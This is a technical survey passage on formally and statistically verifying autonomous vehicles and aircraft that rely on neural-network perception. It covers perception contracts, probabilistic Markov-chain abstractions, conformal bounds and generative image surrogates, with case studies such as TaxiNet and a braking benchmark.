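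When two learned components estimate the same quantity, their developers have to divide the assumption about its accuracy between them. Suppose a controller averages the distances reported by a camera network and a laser-scanner network, and can tolerate an error of 1 meter in the average. One valid division allows each network an error of 1 meter. Another allows the camera network 1.5 meters and the laser network 0.5. Neither division is weaker than the other, so there is no single weakest assumption for each network, and the teams building them have to negotiate an error budget. Păsăreanu and colleagues leave the automatic division of assumptions to future work. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called Pacti that does a related calculation. Given a contract for the whole system and one for the controller,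 Pacti computes the contract that perception has to meet.

Contracts can also connect networks that run one at a time. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) trained separate controllers for a simulated race car, which senses the walls with 1,081 laser measurements, to handle straight segments and regular and sharp turns in each direction. For each type of segment, an algorithm proposes a region of states in which the car may enter and another in which it must leave. A closed-loop verifier proves that the car gets safely from one to the other. If every exit region fits inside the entry region of every possible next segment, the car is safe on a track of any length built from these segments.

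Another network in the car uses the laser measurements to select a controller. It can select the wrong one, because a sharp turn looks like a straight segment while the corner is still out of range. Ivanov and colleagues verify this network together with all the controllers it might select, without assuming that its choice is correct. Their contracts therefore separate the segments of the track rather than the networks. They do not have to write a specification for this network, but they still have to analyze the networks for each segment jointly.

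Circular assumptions can make reasoning from contracts invalid. Suppose that components X and Y each satisfy the contract "if my input is at most 1, my output is at most 1", and that each one's output is the other's input. These contracts don't guarantee that both outputs are at most 1, because if each component copies its input, both can output 5 forever without breaking either contract. The guarantee does hold if each output depends only on the other component's output one step earlier, and both outputs start at or below 1. The proof is by induction over time, since neither output can be the first to exceed 1. According to the 2018 proposal, circular rules need an induction of this kind, over time or over the formulas to prove. The planner and the predictor in Ullrich and colleagues' driving example would need such a delay too.

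### Perception contracts

The weakest assumption depends only on the rest of the system, not on how well any particular network performs. A second line of work, which started with Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, also uses data about the actual network. Its central object is a perception contract M, which gives for each true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates. It has to meet two conditions:

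- **Conformance:** in every state and environment under consideration, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** the system stays safe even if the controller receives the worst estimate in M(x) each time.

A contract can permit larger errors in states where they do less harm, which a single error bound for all states cannot. Because M replaces the camera and the network, established methods for control systems can prove correctness. Conformance is the difficult condition. Mitra and colleagues emphasize that a network verifier cannot check it, because a perception contract relates the network's output to the true state rather than to the network's input. No formula specifies which images a given state can produce.

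Researchers therefore estimate conformance from samples. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, did this for a simulated aircraft that lands by camera from 2,300 meters away, and for a drone that flies through a series of gates. If a share p̂ of n random samples conforms, the true share p satisfies

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. To be 99% confident that p is at most one percentage point below p̂, one needs about 23,000 samples. This formula requires a contract chosen before the samples are drawn, but the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples, so a strict guarantee would need a fresh set.

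A bigger problem is that the safety proof needs every estimate during a landing to conform. If a landing uses 100 estimates and each independently has a 99% chance of conforming, all of them conform in only about 37% of landings. The proof does not cover a landing with even one nonconforming estimate, though such an estimate does not necessarily cause a crash.

The method also has to avoid circular reasoning. Conformance has to cover every state the aircraft can reach, but engineers need the contract to find out which states those are. Li and colleagues therefore start with a very generous estimate of the reachable states, learn a contract that covers it, and then use the contract to prove a much tighter limit.

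If the proof fails, their algorithm narrows the range of environments or initial states and learns a new contract. The result is a set of conditions, such as ranges of ambient light and sun angle, under which the system is safe if the network conforms to the contract. For the landing system, the algorithm also found conditions that could lead to violations, including a low sun. An engineer could use such results to define the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work.

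### Correcting estimates during operation

A perception contract cannot serve directly as a monitor, because checking whether an estimate lies in M(x) requires the true state x. Several researchers therefore reverse the contract, mapping each estimate to the true states that could have produced it. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) takes this approach, and Miao, Darir and Mitra use it in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) to change the estimates before they reach the controller.

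Their test case is a simulated car that follows another car and keeps to its lane. One network detects the car ahead and another detects the lane. The correction has three steps:

1. A third network takes their estimates and produces a set of possible true states. Miao and colleagues trained it on about 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states from three hours of simulated driving.
2. A formula scores the risk of each state in the set, based on how close the car would be to a collision or to leaving its lane.
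3. The controller receives the riskiest state in the set in place of the original estimate.

Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected system is safe if the true state always lies in the set and if any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The second condition is natural for braking, since braking hard enough to avoid a nearby car is also enough to avoid a distant one. It is less natural for steering, because a car near the right edge of its lane has to steer left, which could be wrong for a car near the left edge.

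They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect estimates, the car was safe in all of them. With the networks' estimates, it was safe in the nine scenarios with clear weather and crashed or left its lane in the 45 with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe, about 73%. In those 33, the car took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect estimates, so the car was not simply braking all the time.

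| Controller | Unsafe without correction | Safe with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic steering | 15 | 15 |

All three rows have the same perception networks and correction, so a perception system that is good enough for one controller may not be good enough for another. In the logs of the 12 remaining failures, Miao and colleagues found moments when the true state was outside the predicted set, which breaks the condition of their proof. On test data, the set contained the true state in 91.2% of cases. They note that any method of learning the set from data has the same weakness.

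*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to give, for each observation, a set that contains the true state with a probability that the user chooses, which makes the chance of a miss explicit. A shield then permits an action only if it is safe for every state in the set. The case study is again an aircraft on a taxiway.

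Neither the 91.2% nor the 73% is the probability that the car drives safely on a given day. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a general limit of contracts. A contract specifies what perception must achieve for the system to be safe, but does not measure how safe the system is when perception falls short.

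## Probabilistic models of networks too large to verify

Engineers can estimate how often a system with imperfect perception fails by replacing the camera and the network with a table of how often the network gives each output in each true state. Such a table is a probabilistic abstraction. Its size depends on the number of states and outputs, not parameters, so the analysis takes no longer for a large network than for a small one. However, the result is a probability estimated from sample images, not a proof.

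### From a table to a Markov chain

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, built such tables for the taxiing network TaxiNet from labeled images. The table for heading contains these counts:

| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 | 95.7% |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 | 67.5% |
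| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 | 51.6% |

Dividing a count by its row total gives a probability. For example, the network estimates "left" in 211 of the 1,972 images in which the aircraft points right, or 10.7%. A second table covers the aircraft's position, in five bands.

The next step is to add the controller and the plant. Each estimate leads to a command, and each command takes the aircraft from its true state to a new one. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is therefore

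P(s → s′) = the sum of α(y | s) over all estimates y whose command takes the aircraft from s to s′,

where α(y | s) is the table's probability of estimate y in state s. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. A program such as PRISM can then compute the probability that the chain reaches an unsafe state within a given number of steps.

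A chain with three states is small enough to work out by hand. A vehicle starts at the center of the road, and its perception errs with probability 0.1 at each step. An error at the center moves the vehicle to the edge, and an error at the edge moves it off the road. When perception is correct, the vehicle returns to the center or stays there.

The vehicle can leave the road within three steps in two ways. It can err at the first two steps, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or it can get the first step right and err at the next two, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. The total probability of leaving the road is therefore 1.9% within three steps, and it rises to 8.0% within 10 steps and about 60% within 100.

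The same arithmetic can be applied to TaxiNet using the published tables. An aircraft in the middle and heading straight has a 61% chance of correctly going straight, a 27% chance of turning right and a 12% chance of turning left. After a mistaken turn to the right, it has a 3.7% chance of turning right again, which exceeds the permitted angle. After a mistaken turn to the left, the chance of a second left turn is below 0.01%, because the network is much better at recognizing a left heading. The aircraft therefore has about a 1% chance of exceeding the permitted angle within two steps, almost always to the right.

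The grid strongly affects such figures. In the earlier model with three position bands, the chance of a failure within two estimates was about 8%, because an aircraft that was in a side band and heading outward left the taxiway as soon as it went straight. With five bands, the aircraft first moves to the next band.

### When errors come in runs

Multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 assumes that an error at one step doesn't make an error at the next step more likely. The table can't confirm this, because it counts images one at a time.

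Suppose that the network always errs in low sun and never otherwise, and that low sun affects one drive in ten and lasts for the whole drive. With images from many drives, engineers would still measure an error rate of 0.1 and build the same chain. But a second error always follows the first, so the vehicle is off the road after two steps in 10% of drives.

| Steps | Off the road, independent errors | Off the road, low sun for the whole drive |
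|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 10% |
| 10 | 8.0% | 10% |
| 100 | 60% | 10% |

Assuming independence can therefore make the estimate too low or too high. For short drives, the chain greatly underestimates the risk. From step 13 on, it overestimates the risk, because nine drives in ten have no errors.

To test the assumption, engineers need recorded sequences instead of single images. They can compare the error rate just after an error with the overall error rate. In the low-sun example, these rates are 100% and 10%, whereas independent errors would give 10% for both. If the rates differ, engineers can add the cause to the state, so that "center, low sun" and "center, no low sun" have separate error rates.

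The assumption matters even more when a system takes repeated readings. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a check on values inside the network that rejects images the network is likely to get wrong. About 82% of images pass, and on those the network's accuracy for heading is 76% instead of 70%. When an image fails, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten failures in a row. In the model, ten failures in a row have a probability of 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But images taken in quick succession show nearly the same scene, so whatever made the first one fail may well affect the other nine.

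### What a sample can prove

Even if errors are independent, the entries in the table are only estimates. Suppose the error rate of 0.1 comes from 10 errors in 100 images. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, a cautious confidence interval for such counts, then extends from 4.9% to 17.6%. If the error rate is p, the vehicle in the example leaves the road within three steps with probability p²(2 − p). This probability, estimated at 1.9%, could therefore be anywhere from 0.5% to 5.7%.

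Zeros in the table are a particular problem because the Markov chain gives those mistakes a probability of zero, when they may only be rare. For example, TaxiNet did not estimate "right" for any of the 2,101 images with a left heading. If the true error rate is p, the probability of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, since −ln 0.05 is about 3. So n independent trials without an error give 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n, which is 0.14% for 2,101 images.

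Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the whole system, but these ignore transitions that never occurred in the data. The computation could not get beyond four steps in two hours, whereas the analysis without intervals took less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps.

By the 3/n rule, showing that an error rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million independent trials without a single error. Frames from the same drive may not be independent. If low sun lasts for whole drives, 10,000 frames from ten drives are only ten trials of whether low sun causes errors. Ten drives without an error leave an upper limit of 26% on the error rate per drive.

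The confidence intervals also don't account for differences in error rate among the true states that one grid cell covers. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies a car that brakes only when its network detects the obstacle ahead. In the paper's synthetic version, the network detects the obstacle with probability 18% at 50 meters and 62% at 30 meters. If one cell covered this whole range, its average detection rate would be too high for the far end.

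They therefore compute a confidence interval for each cell, fit a smooth curve to all the data, and widen each interval by how much the curve changes within the cell. PRISM then finds the worst result possible with rates within the intervals. For every cell size they tried, the resulting range contained the measured probability that a car starting 50 meters away at 20 meters per second stops in time. Without the widening, it did so only for very small cells.

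Small cells have a drawback too, because each contains fewer images and so has a wider confidence interval. All the intervals must be right at once, so for 95% confidence over 50 cells, each interval needs 99.9% confidence. The guarantee assumes that the real detection rate varies no more within a cell than the fitted curve does. The model still draws each detection independently of the previous one.

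*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the independence assumption by sampling starting states instead of single images. For each sampled state, the researchers try to prove that the system stays safe for a fixed number of steps, whatever images a learned image generator produces along the way. From the share that passes, they calculate a lower limit on the share of all starting states that are safe, using nearly the same formula as for the conformance of a perception contract. If all of 1,000 sampled states pass, the limit is 95.7% at 95% confidence. (The 3/n rule would give 99.7%, but it only works when there are no failures.) Each proof covers the worst possible sequence of images, so runs of errors don't weaken the guarantee, but it does depend on the generator being able to produce a close match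 to every image the real camera might take.

### One table for each condition

TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly in 70% of images. When Watson and colleagues split the images by lighting, accuracy was 91.25% in bright images and 53.87% in dark ones. They therefore built a separate table and Markov chain for each lighting condition.

Their method describes a journey as a sequence of scenarios, each with one condition lasting a fixed number of steps, here 20. For each scenario, they compute a matrix that converts the probabilities of all states at the start into those at the end, along with the probability of failure. Multiplying these matrices gives the result for any sequence. Computing the matrices took about 80 seconds for TaxiNet, and combining them takes almost no extra time. By comparison, computing the failure probabilities for 64 consecutive bright scenarios as a single chain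 took 482 seconds.

The table below shows the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the center line or turns too far in two scenarios. The aircraft starts centered and straight with probability at least 90%, and otherwise starts in the worst possible state.

| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
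| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

Most of the 3.0% comes from allowing for a bad start. If the aircraft is certain to start centered and straight, it fails in 0.9% of bright runs, compared with about 30% after just 20 steps in the dark. The single table overestimates the risk in bright light by a factor of ten and underestimates it in the dark. Using it amounts to choosing the lighting at random for every image, which unrealistically lets day and night alternate from one step to the next.

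The second case study is a simulated model race car that senses the walls with 21 laser measurements. The scenarios are straight segments, left turns and right turns. From a similarly good start, the car has a 6.9% probability of failing during four consecutive right turns and a 33.8% probability of failing during four consecutive left turns. A designer might therefore accept a clockwise track and improve the system before trying a counterclockwise one.

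On four straight segments, the computed probability of failure is zero. The car might still crash there, because the tables come from about 1,000 simulated measurements per state, and by the 3/n rule each could miss errors that occur up to 0.3% of the time. The model also assumes that the controller always knows which type of segment it is on, an assumption Ivanov and colleagues did not need for their race car.

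Engineers often don't know in advance in what order conditions will occur. For such cases, Watson and colleagues look for a condition φ on the probabilities of the states that satisfies two requirements in every scenario:

1. If φ holds at the start, the scenario fails with a probability of at most ε.
2. If the system survives the scenario, φ holds again at the end.

Any sequence of k scenarios then fails with a probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, whatever their order.

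In the three-state example, each step can serve as a scenario, and φ can be "the vehicle is at the edge with probability at most 0.1". The next step then fails with probability at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, and a vehicle that is still on the road is again at the edge with probability at most 0.1. The resulting bound on the probability of failure is 3.0% over 3 steps and 63% over 100 steps, compared with exact values of 1.9% and 60%.

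For TaxiNet in any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, Watson and colleagues use ε = 0.306. The bound is then 52% for two scenarios and 84% for five, so it is of little use for longer journeys. In bright light alone, ε = 0.01 works, and the bound for ten scenarios is 9.6%. For the race car on any track, the smallest ε they found was 0.74, which drops to 0.13 if the track has no left turns. They warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the models are highly simplified. The comparisons between conditions are probably more useful.

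### Conformal prediction

Engineers can look for a limit that the perception error will rarely exceed, instead of estimating the probability of each output. Conformal prediction computes this limit from a set of measured errors, called the calibration data. With 99 measured errors, for example, engineers can use the 95th smallest as the limit. If the next error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 values, it has a 95% chance of being no larger than this limit.

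With N calibration values and a permitted failure probability α, the bound is the value at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The method works for any network and any distribution of errors. A 95% bound requires at least 19 calibration values.

The main requirement is exchangeability, which means that the joint probability of the old and new values does not depend on their order. Independent samples from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. The guarantee is an average over all conditions, so if one drive in ten is at night, a 95% bound could hold for 99% of daytime drives and only 59% of nighttime drives.

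Successive errors within a drive are usually not exchangeable, because each error affects where the car goes and what its camera sees next. But engineers can treat a whole drive as one sample and use its largest error as the calibration value. The errors within a drive can then depend on one another in any way, as long as the drives are exchangeable. In the example of errors caused by low sun, a 95% bound would have to cover those errors, since they occur in a tenth of drives.

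A single bound on perception error for the whole drive can be needlessly loose if perception is poor only in certain places. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, December 2025) presents a method that divides the state space into regions and computes a bound for each. The calibration value for a region is the largest error in a run while the system is in that region. Each region gets its own permitted failure probability, and these add up to α. A forward reachability tool then computes the sets of states the system can reach, allowing for the worst error within the local bound at each step. With a probability of at least 1 − α, a new run stays inside these sets from beginning to end.

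They tested the method with α = 5% on two simulated systems and compared it with an earlier method whose bounds depend on time instead of place. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a weak car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, and a network estimates its position from images. The other system is a model race car that takes a corner using laser measurements. The table compares the versions that had the smallest reachable sets.

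| | Mountain Car, by region | Mountain Car, by time | Race car, by region | Race car, by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total size of the reachable sets | 4.36 | 5.51 | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Test runs within the error bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Verification time in hours | 256 | 48 | 213 | 196 |

On Mountain Car, dividing the space into seven regions made the sets 21% smaller but took five times as long. With only two regions, the sets were much larger than those of the earlier method. On the race car, the total size hardly changed, but the verified distance to the nearest wall increased from 19.8 to 21.0 centimeters.

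A 95% guarantee allows one run in twenty to leave the computed sets, which is far too many for a car or aircraft. Engineers would need at least 9,999 calibration runs to reduce this to one run in 10,000, and more if they divide the permitted failures among several regions.

The calibration runs also have to use the same controller, because a different controller leads the system to different states. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* discusses this problem for its shield against unsafe actions. The shield changes the robot's actions and therefore the images it sees, which the original calibration data no longer represent. Repeating the calibration with new data collected with the shield in place might help, but the paper leaves this to future work.

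In their tests on a simulated taxiing robot, raising the required confidence from 95% to 99.5% made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway, but it also got stuck more often because no action was safe in all the states it had to account for. At 99% and above, it was less likely to complete a run than with a shield that treated the network's estimate as correct.

### When conditions change

Error tables and conformal bounds apply only to the conditions under which engineers collected the data. A difference between those conditions and the ones in operation is called a distribution shift. A shift can occur even if the data included every type of image seen in operation. For example, if an airport has more night traffic than the data set, a table for all images combined will underestimate the error rate.

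Geng and colleagues simulated a distribution shift by blurring the Mountain Car images, which had been sharp during training. They used the same blur in the calibration and test runs. The result therefore shows that the bounds can hold for a network that performs poorly under known conditions, but not that they would still hold if the blur changed after calibration.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, try to measure whether a guarantee carries over to a new environment:

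1. In the original environment, they compute a confidence interval for each entry in the table. PRISM then finds the lowest probability of success that these intervals allow.
2. In the new environment, they collect fresh data and calculate, for each state, how plausible different error rates are in light of these data.
3. They compute the probability that the new error rates lie inside the original intervals. This is their confidence that the old model still applies in that state.

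Their test system is a simulated agent that moves toward a waypoint using noisy estimates of its position. In the original environment, the guaranteed probability of success was 58%, although the agent succeeded in every test run. For four new data sets from the same environment, the confidence that the model still applied was between 65% and 78%. They then created ten other environments by adding a constant error to the estimates. The success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the confidence was zero in all ten.

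The method clearly separated the two groups, but the shifts were large. Peper and colleagues excluded smaller shifts because they could not determine whether those environments were really outside the model. Engineers would most need a reliable test in these borderline cases. The confidence figures are also medians over all states, so the model may fit much worse in almost half of them. A strict guarantee would have to use the lowest value, which the researchers found too sensitive to states with little data.

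Wider intervals make it more likely that the old model covers a new environment, but lower the guaranteed probability of success. The method also needs labeled data from the new environment before the system operates there, so it cannot detect conditions that nobody has thought to sample.

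## Covering the inputs that a real system meets

Unlike an estimate from samples, a proof covers every image in a set, but someone has to define that set first. For a camera network it could be any of these:

- A local set contains the images within a small distance of one test image, for example all versions in which no color value has moved by more than 2 of its 255 steps.
- The operational set contains every image that the camera can produce within the operational design domain.
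- The full pixel set contains every possible array of pixel values, most of which look like static on an old television.

Engineers want proofs about the operational set, but most robustness results are about local sets.

### What a local set leaves out

Cutting each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network into ten ranges gives 100,000 (10^5) cells, which a tool can check one by one. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input values. Cutting each of those into only two ranges gives 2^150,528 cells, a number with more than 45,000 digits.

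Verification tools don't have to check cells one at a time, and they can often handle a local set around a large image. If every value can change by up to two steps in either direction, that set contains about 5^150,528 images, but they all show the same scene from the same place in the same light.

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) points out that a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel, and that pixel bounds wide enough to allow for it prove nothing. Suppose a camera with a 60-degree field of view turns by about a quarter of a degree, which shifts its 224-column image sideways by one column. A white road marking with a pixel value of 230 now covers a column that used to show asphalt with a value of 90, so those pixels change by 140. A local set that includes the new image has to allow changes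 of that size. It therefore also includes an image without any marking, because lowering the white pixels by 140 turns them into asphalt, and no useful lane detector gives the same answer with and without the marking.

Covering the operational set with many local sets doesn't work either. A local set that allows brightness to change by up to two levels in either direction covers five levels, so covering a range of 100 levels takes 20 test images. If nine other factors, such as the position of the car and the wetness of the road, also need 20 values each, covering every combination takes 20^10, or about 10 trillion, test images.

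Luo and Liu's experiments on parked aircraft illustrate the local sets that researchers use in practice. They chose 200 seed images from more than 7,000 and let the brightness vary by 1 or 2 steps out of 255, or the contrast by up to 1%. They also pasted people and vehicles into the scenes. With one added object that didn't overlap the aircraft, they verified 199 of the 200 images, but they allowed large errors of up to 10 degrees of rotation, 4 meters along two axes and 20 meters along the third. With limits ten times stricter, they verified 10 of 97 images, although 86 of the 97 passed a test with 100 random samples.

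These sets contain weighted averages of a few images, which limits what a pasted object can represent. Averaging pictures of the same apron with and without a truck gives a half-transparent truck. The proof therefore covers the truck at varying levels of transparency, but not the same truck parked a meter to the left.

The full pixel set is easy to define because it is a box, and a few useful properties hold on it. For example, a tool could prove that a steering network never outputs an angle above 20 degrees, whatever the image. But a car that needs its camera to stay in its lane can't stay there for every possible pixel array, because those arrays include random noise.

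### Why the operational set has no formula

Let x be the state of the system, such as the distance to the car ahead, and let e be everything else that affects the image. The camera turns both into an image P(x, e). The operational set for state x consists of the images P(x, e) for every permitted e. However, nobody can list every permitted e or write P in a form that a verifier accepts.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of requiring a network to recognize every image of a car 5 meters ahead. These images depend on the car's appearance, the weather and the other objects on the road. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) describes the corresponding task for an aircraft on the ground, which is to define all pixel arrays that look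 like a runway.

Asking for such a formula is also somewhat circular. If engineers had a formula that could determine from the pixels whether a car is 5 meters ahead, they wouldn't need to train a network to do it. So researchers instead model how a few physical quantities produce an image, and the verifier varies those quantities rather than the pixels.

### Moving objects instead of changing pixels

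Take a row of black pixels with a white bar that is one pixel wide and starts at position p. When p lies between 3 and 4, the bar covers part of pixel 3 and part of pixel 4, so their brightness is 4 − p and p − 3. A very simple network could estimate the position as

3 × (pixel 3) + 4 × (pixel 4),

which equals p exactly. A tool that knows only that each pixel lies between 0 and 1 concludes that the estimate lies between 0 and 7. A tool that keeps both pixels as functions of p gets the correct range, 3 to 4.

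Estornell and colleagues apply this idea to whole scenes in a closed loop. Earlier methods moved or rotated the entire image at once, but in a real scene one object may turn while another slides. In their method, someone first divides the scene into objects and specifies how the system's state moves each one. For Acrobot, a standard test problem with two linked arms, the first arm rotates about a fixed point. The second arm rotates too, and its joint travels with the end of the first. The analysis then has three steps:

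1. For each object, bound every pixel from above and below by linear functions of the object's angle and position.
2. Combine the objects into one picture, allowing for one object hiding another, and bound the result in the same way.
3. Use these bounds as the controller's input in an ordinary forward reachability analysis.

A color image of 100 by 100 pixels gives a network 30,000 inputs, but in Acrobot the two angles determine all of them. Bounding the images for one time step took 26 seconds at this size and about 2 seconds for 10 by 10 images. The enclosures stayed useful for several steps before loosening, and tended to be looser for larger images.

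The result is a proof that covers every image the specified movements generate, in simulated scenes of a few cleanly separated objects. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that using it in the real world would also require a guarantee that the simulation matches reality. The same mathematics can handle changes in brightness and contrast, but their experiments only move objects.

### Exact models of image formation

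If the scene is simple enough, engineers can calculate the image from the geometry of the camera. In the pinhole model, a point X meters to the side and Z meters ahead appears f·X/Z pixels from the center of the image, where f depends on the lens. With f = 1,000, a runway edge 20 meters to the side appears 20 pixels from the center when it is 1,000 meters ahead and 40 pixels when it is 500 meters ahead.

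A ReLU network can't represent this division exactly, because its output is piecewise linear. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, avoid the problem by describing the aircraft's state by where the ends of the runway's edges appear in the picture, instead of by altitude and distance. A ReLU network whose weights they set by hand can then do the remaining calculation, which decides whether each pixel is black or white. They join this network to the landing controller and divide the possible states into regions. For each region, they calculate from the equations of motion which commands are acceptable, and an ordinary verifier checks that the joined network issues only those.

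This camera model isn't trained on data, so it has no errors from learning. But it represents the world as two line segments, with each pixel either on or off, and leaves out clouds, shadows and other markings on the ground.

*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) extends the approach to flat objects of known shape, such as traffic signs and runway markings. It builds the object from polygons (a stop sign takes eight) and derives a model that draws the object from any camera position. It then uses the model to train a network that estimates the camera's position and angle, with a proven limit on the network's error. A certified detector and a filter first remove other objects from the picture. The limit holds if the sign is fully visible, if clearly different camera positions produce different images,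 and if the real image differs from the generated one in at most a set number of pixels. The last condition again concerns the real camera, and geometry alone can't establish it.

Richer scenes need a description built from data. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) uses Gaussian splats, which represent a place as many blurred three-dimensional blobs. The method computes lower and upper limits on the value of every pixel over a continuous range of camera positions. With these limits, a tool can prove statements such as "no object is visible while the camera pans through this angle". The proof applies to the splats and doesn't show that they match the actual place.

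### A learned image generator for taxiing

A perception surrogate is a model that replaces the camera in the analysis by generating the images it would produce in each state. Katz and colleagues introduced this approach in a 2022 journal paper, for a small network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The network, which is much smaller than Boeing's 24-layer TaxiNet, receives grayscale images of only 8 by 16 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance p from the center line and its heading error θ. The steering angle is −0.74p − 0.44θ.

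The researchers collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator and trained a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one network learns to generate images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The generator takes the aircraft's state and two latents, which are extra inputs that account for differences between images of the same state, such as whether a dash of the center line is visible. Verifiers of the time could not handle the design that produced the best images, so the researchers trained a simpler network to imitate it. Another small generator, trained directly as a GAN, produced only images of the gaps between the dashes.

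Joining the generator to the steering network gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128. Katz and colleagues divided the aircraft's states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each, and worked out which cells the aircraft could move to from each one. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts anywhere on it with a reasonably small heading error. From any heading error below 10 degrees, the set of possible states shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region near the center line.

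These proofs cover every image the generator can produce with latents in the permitted range, which was originally −1 to 1. After their first verification runs, the researchers noticed that the generator often produced flawed images near the ends of that range, so they narrowed it to −0.8 to 0.8. This was a reasonable repair, but the method's latents have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which runway conditions the narrower range leaves out.

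Katz and colleagues measured how much the generator misses by using a verifier to find the generated image closest to each training image. The generator's recall is the share of training images with a close enough match. Exact matches are unlikely, so the proof may not strictly cover even the training images. Those images all came from one 200-meter stretch of one runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to future work.

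### The braking benchmark

Cai and colleagues reduced the overestimation in this kind of analysis by including the equations of motion in the query and analyzing two control steps at once. This shrank the final set of reachable cells in the taxiing problem from 661 to 240. They also introduced a harder problem, which has since become the main benchmark for perception surrogates.

In the benchmark, a car approaches a stationary vehicle and has to stop before hitting it. The distance, from 0 to 60 meters, and the speed, from 0 to 30 meters per second, are each divided into 100 ranges, which makes 10,000 cells. Twenty times a second, a perception network estimates the distance from an image of 32 by 32 pixels, and a control network turns the estimate and the speed into a braking command. The tool competition for closed loops still lacks a benchmark in which a camera network feeds a control network.

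For the grayscale version, Cai and colleagues found collisions in 3,463 cells by simulation and proved 2,669 cells safe. For the other 3,868, more than 38%, they neither found a collision nor proved safety. When they analyzed one step at a time, they could not prove any cell safe, even for a car moving slowly 60 meters from the obstacle. Such a car moves less than 2 centimeters in one step, while a cell is 60 centimeters long. But a few of the states in the cell cross into the next one, so the analysis counts all of the next cell as reachable. As this repeats, the cells counted as reachable extend all the way to the obstacle.

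Analyzing three steps at once gave the 2,669 proofs, and longer sequences took too much computation. Lowering the control rate from 20 to 5 commands per second reduced the share of cells left open to 3.5%, because the car moves further in each step. This made the controller easier to verify but less safe, since the car braked slightly worse and simulations found 4.4% more unsafe cells.

### Deterministic world models

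Latents without a physical meaning cause a second problem. Nobody knows what range they should have, so researchers choose a wide one, and the verifier then has to consider many images that the camera would never produce. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, first released December 2025) removes the latents and uses a deterministic world model that generates exactly one image for each state.

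They train it to generate an image that matches the real one, with more weight on pixels that influence the controller, and that leads the controller to issue the same command. To find the influential pixels, they cover small patches of the image and measure how much the command changes.

A later revision of the paper compares this model with a GAN on four simulated systems. The margin in the table is the amount by which the system meets or misses its requirement. The verifier computes a range for this margin, and a narrower range is more likely to show whether the system meets the requirement.

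| System | Command error, GAN | Command error, world model | Width of margin, GAN | Width of margin, world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.064 | 0.014 | 0.963 | 0.014 |
| Mountain Car | 0.311 | 0.018 | 0.322 | 0.173 |
| Pendulum | 0.020 | 0.013 | 1.533 | 0.793 |
| Braking | 0.123 | 0.025 | 1.832 | 0.477 |

Part of this advantage comes from proving less, because an analysis with one image per state leaves out changes in light, weather and background, which makes its enclosures tighter. A real camera produces different images in the same state, though Geng and colleagues consider the variation from a GAN's latents spurious, and much of it probably is. They acknowledge that the model may struggle with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting.

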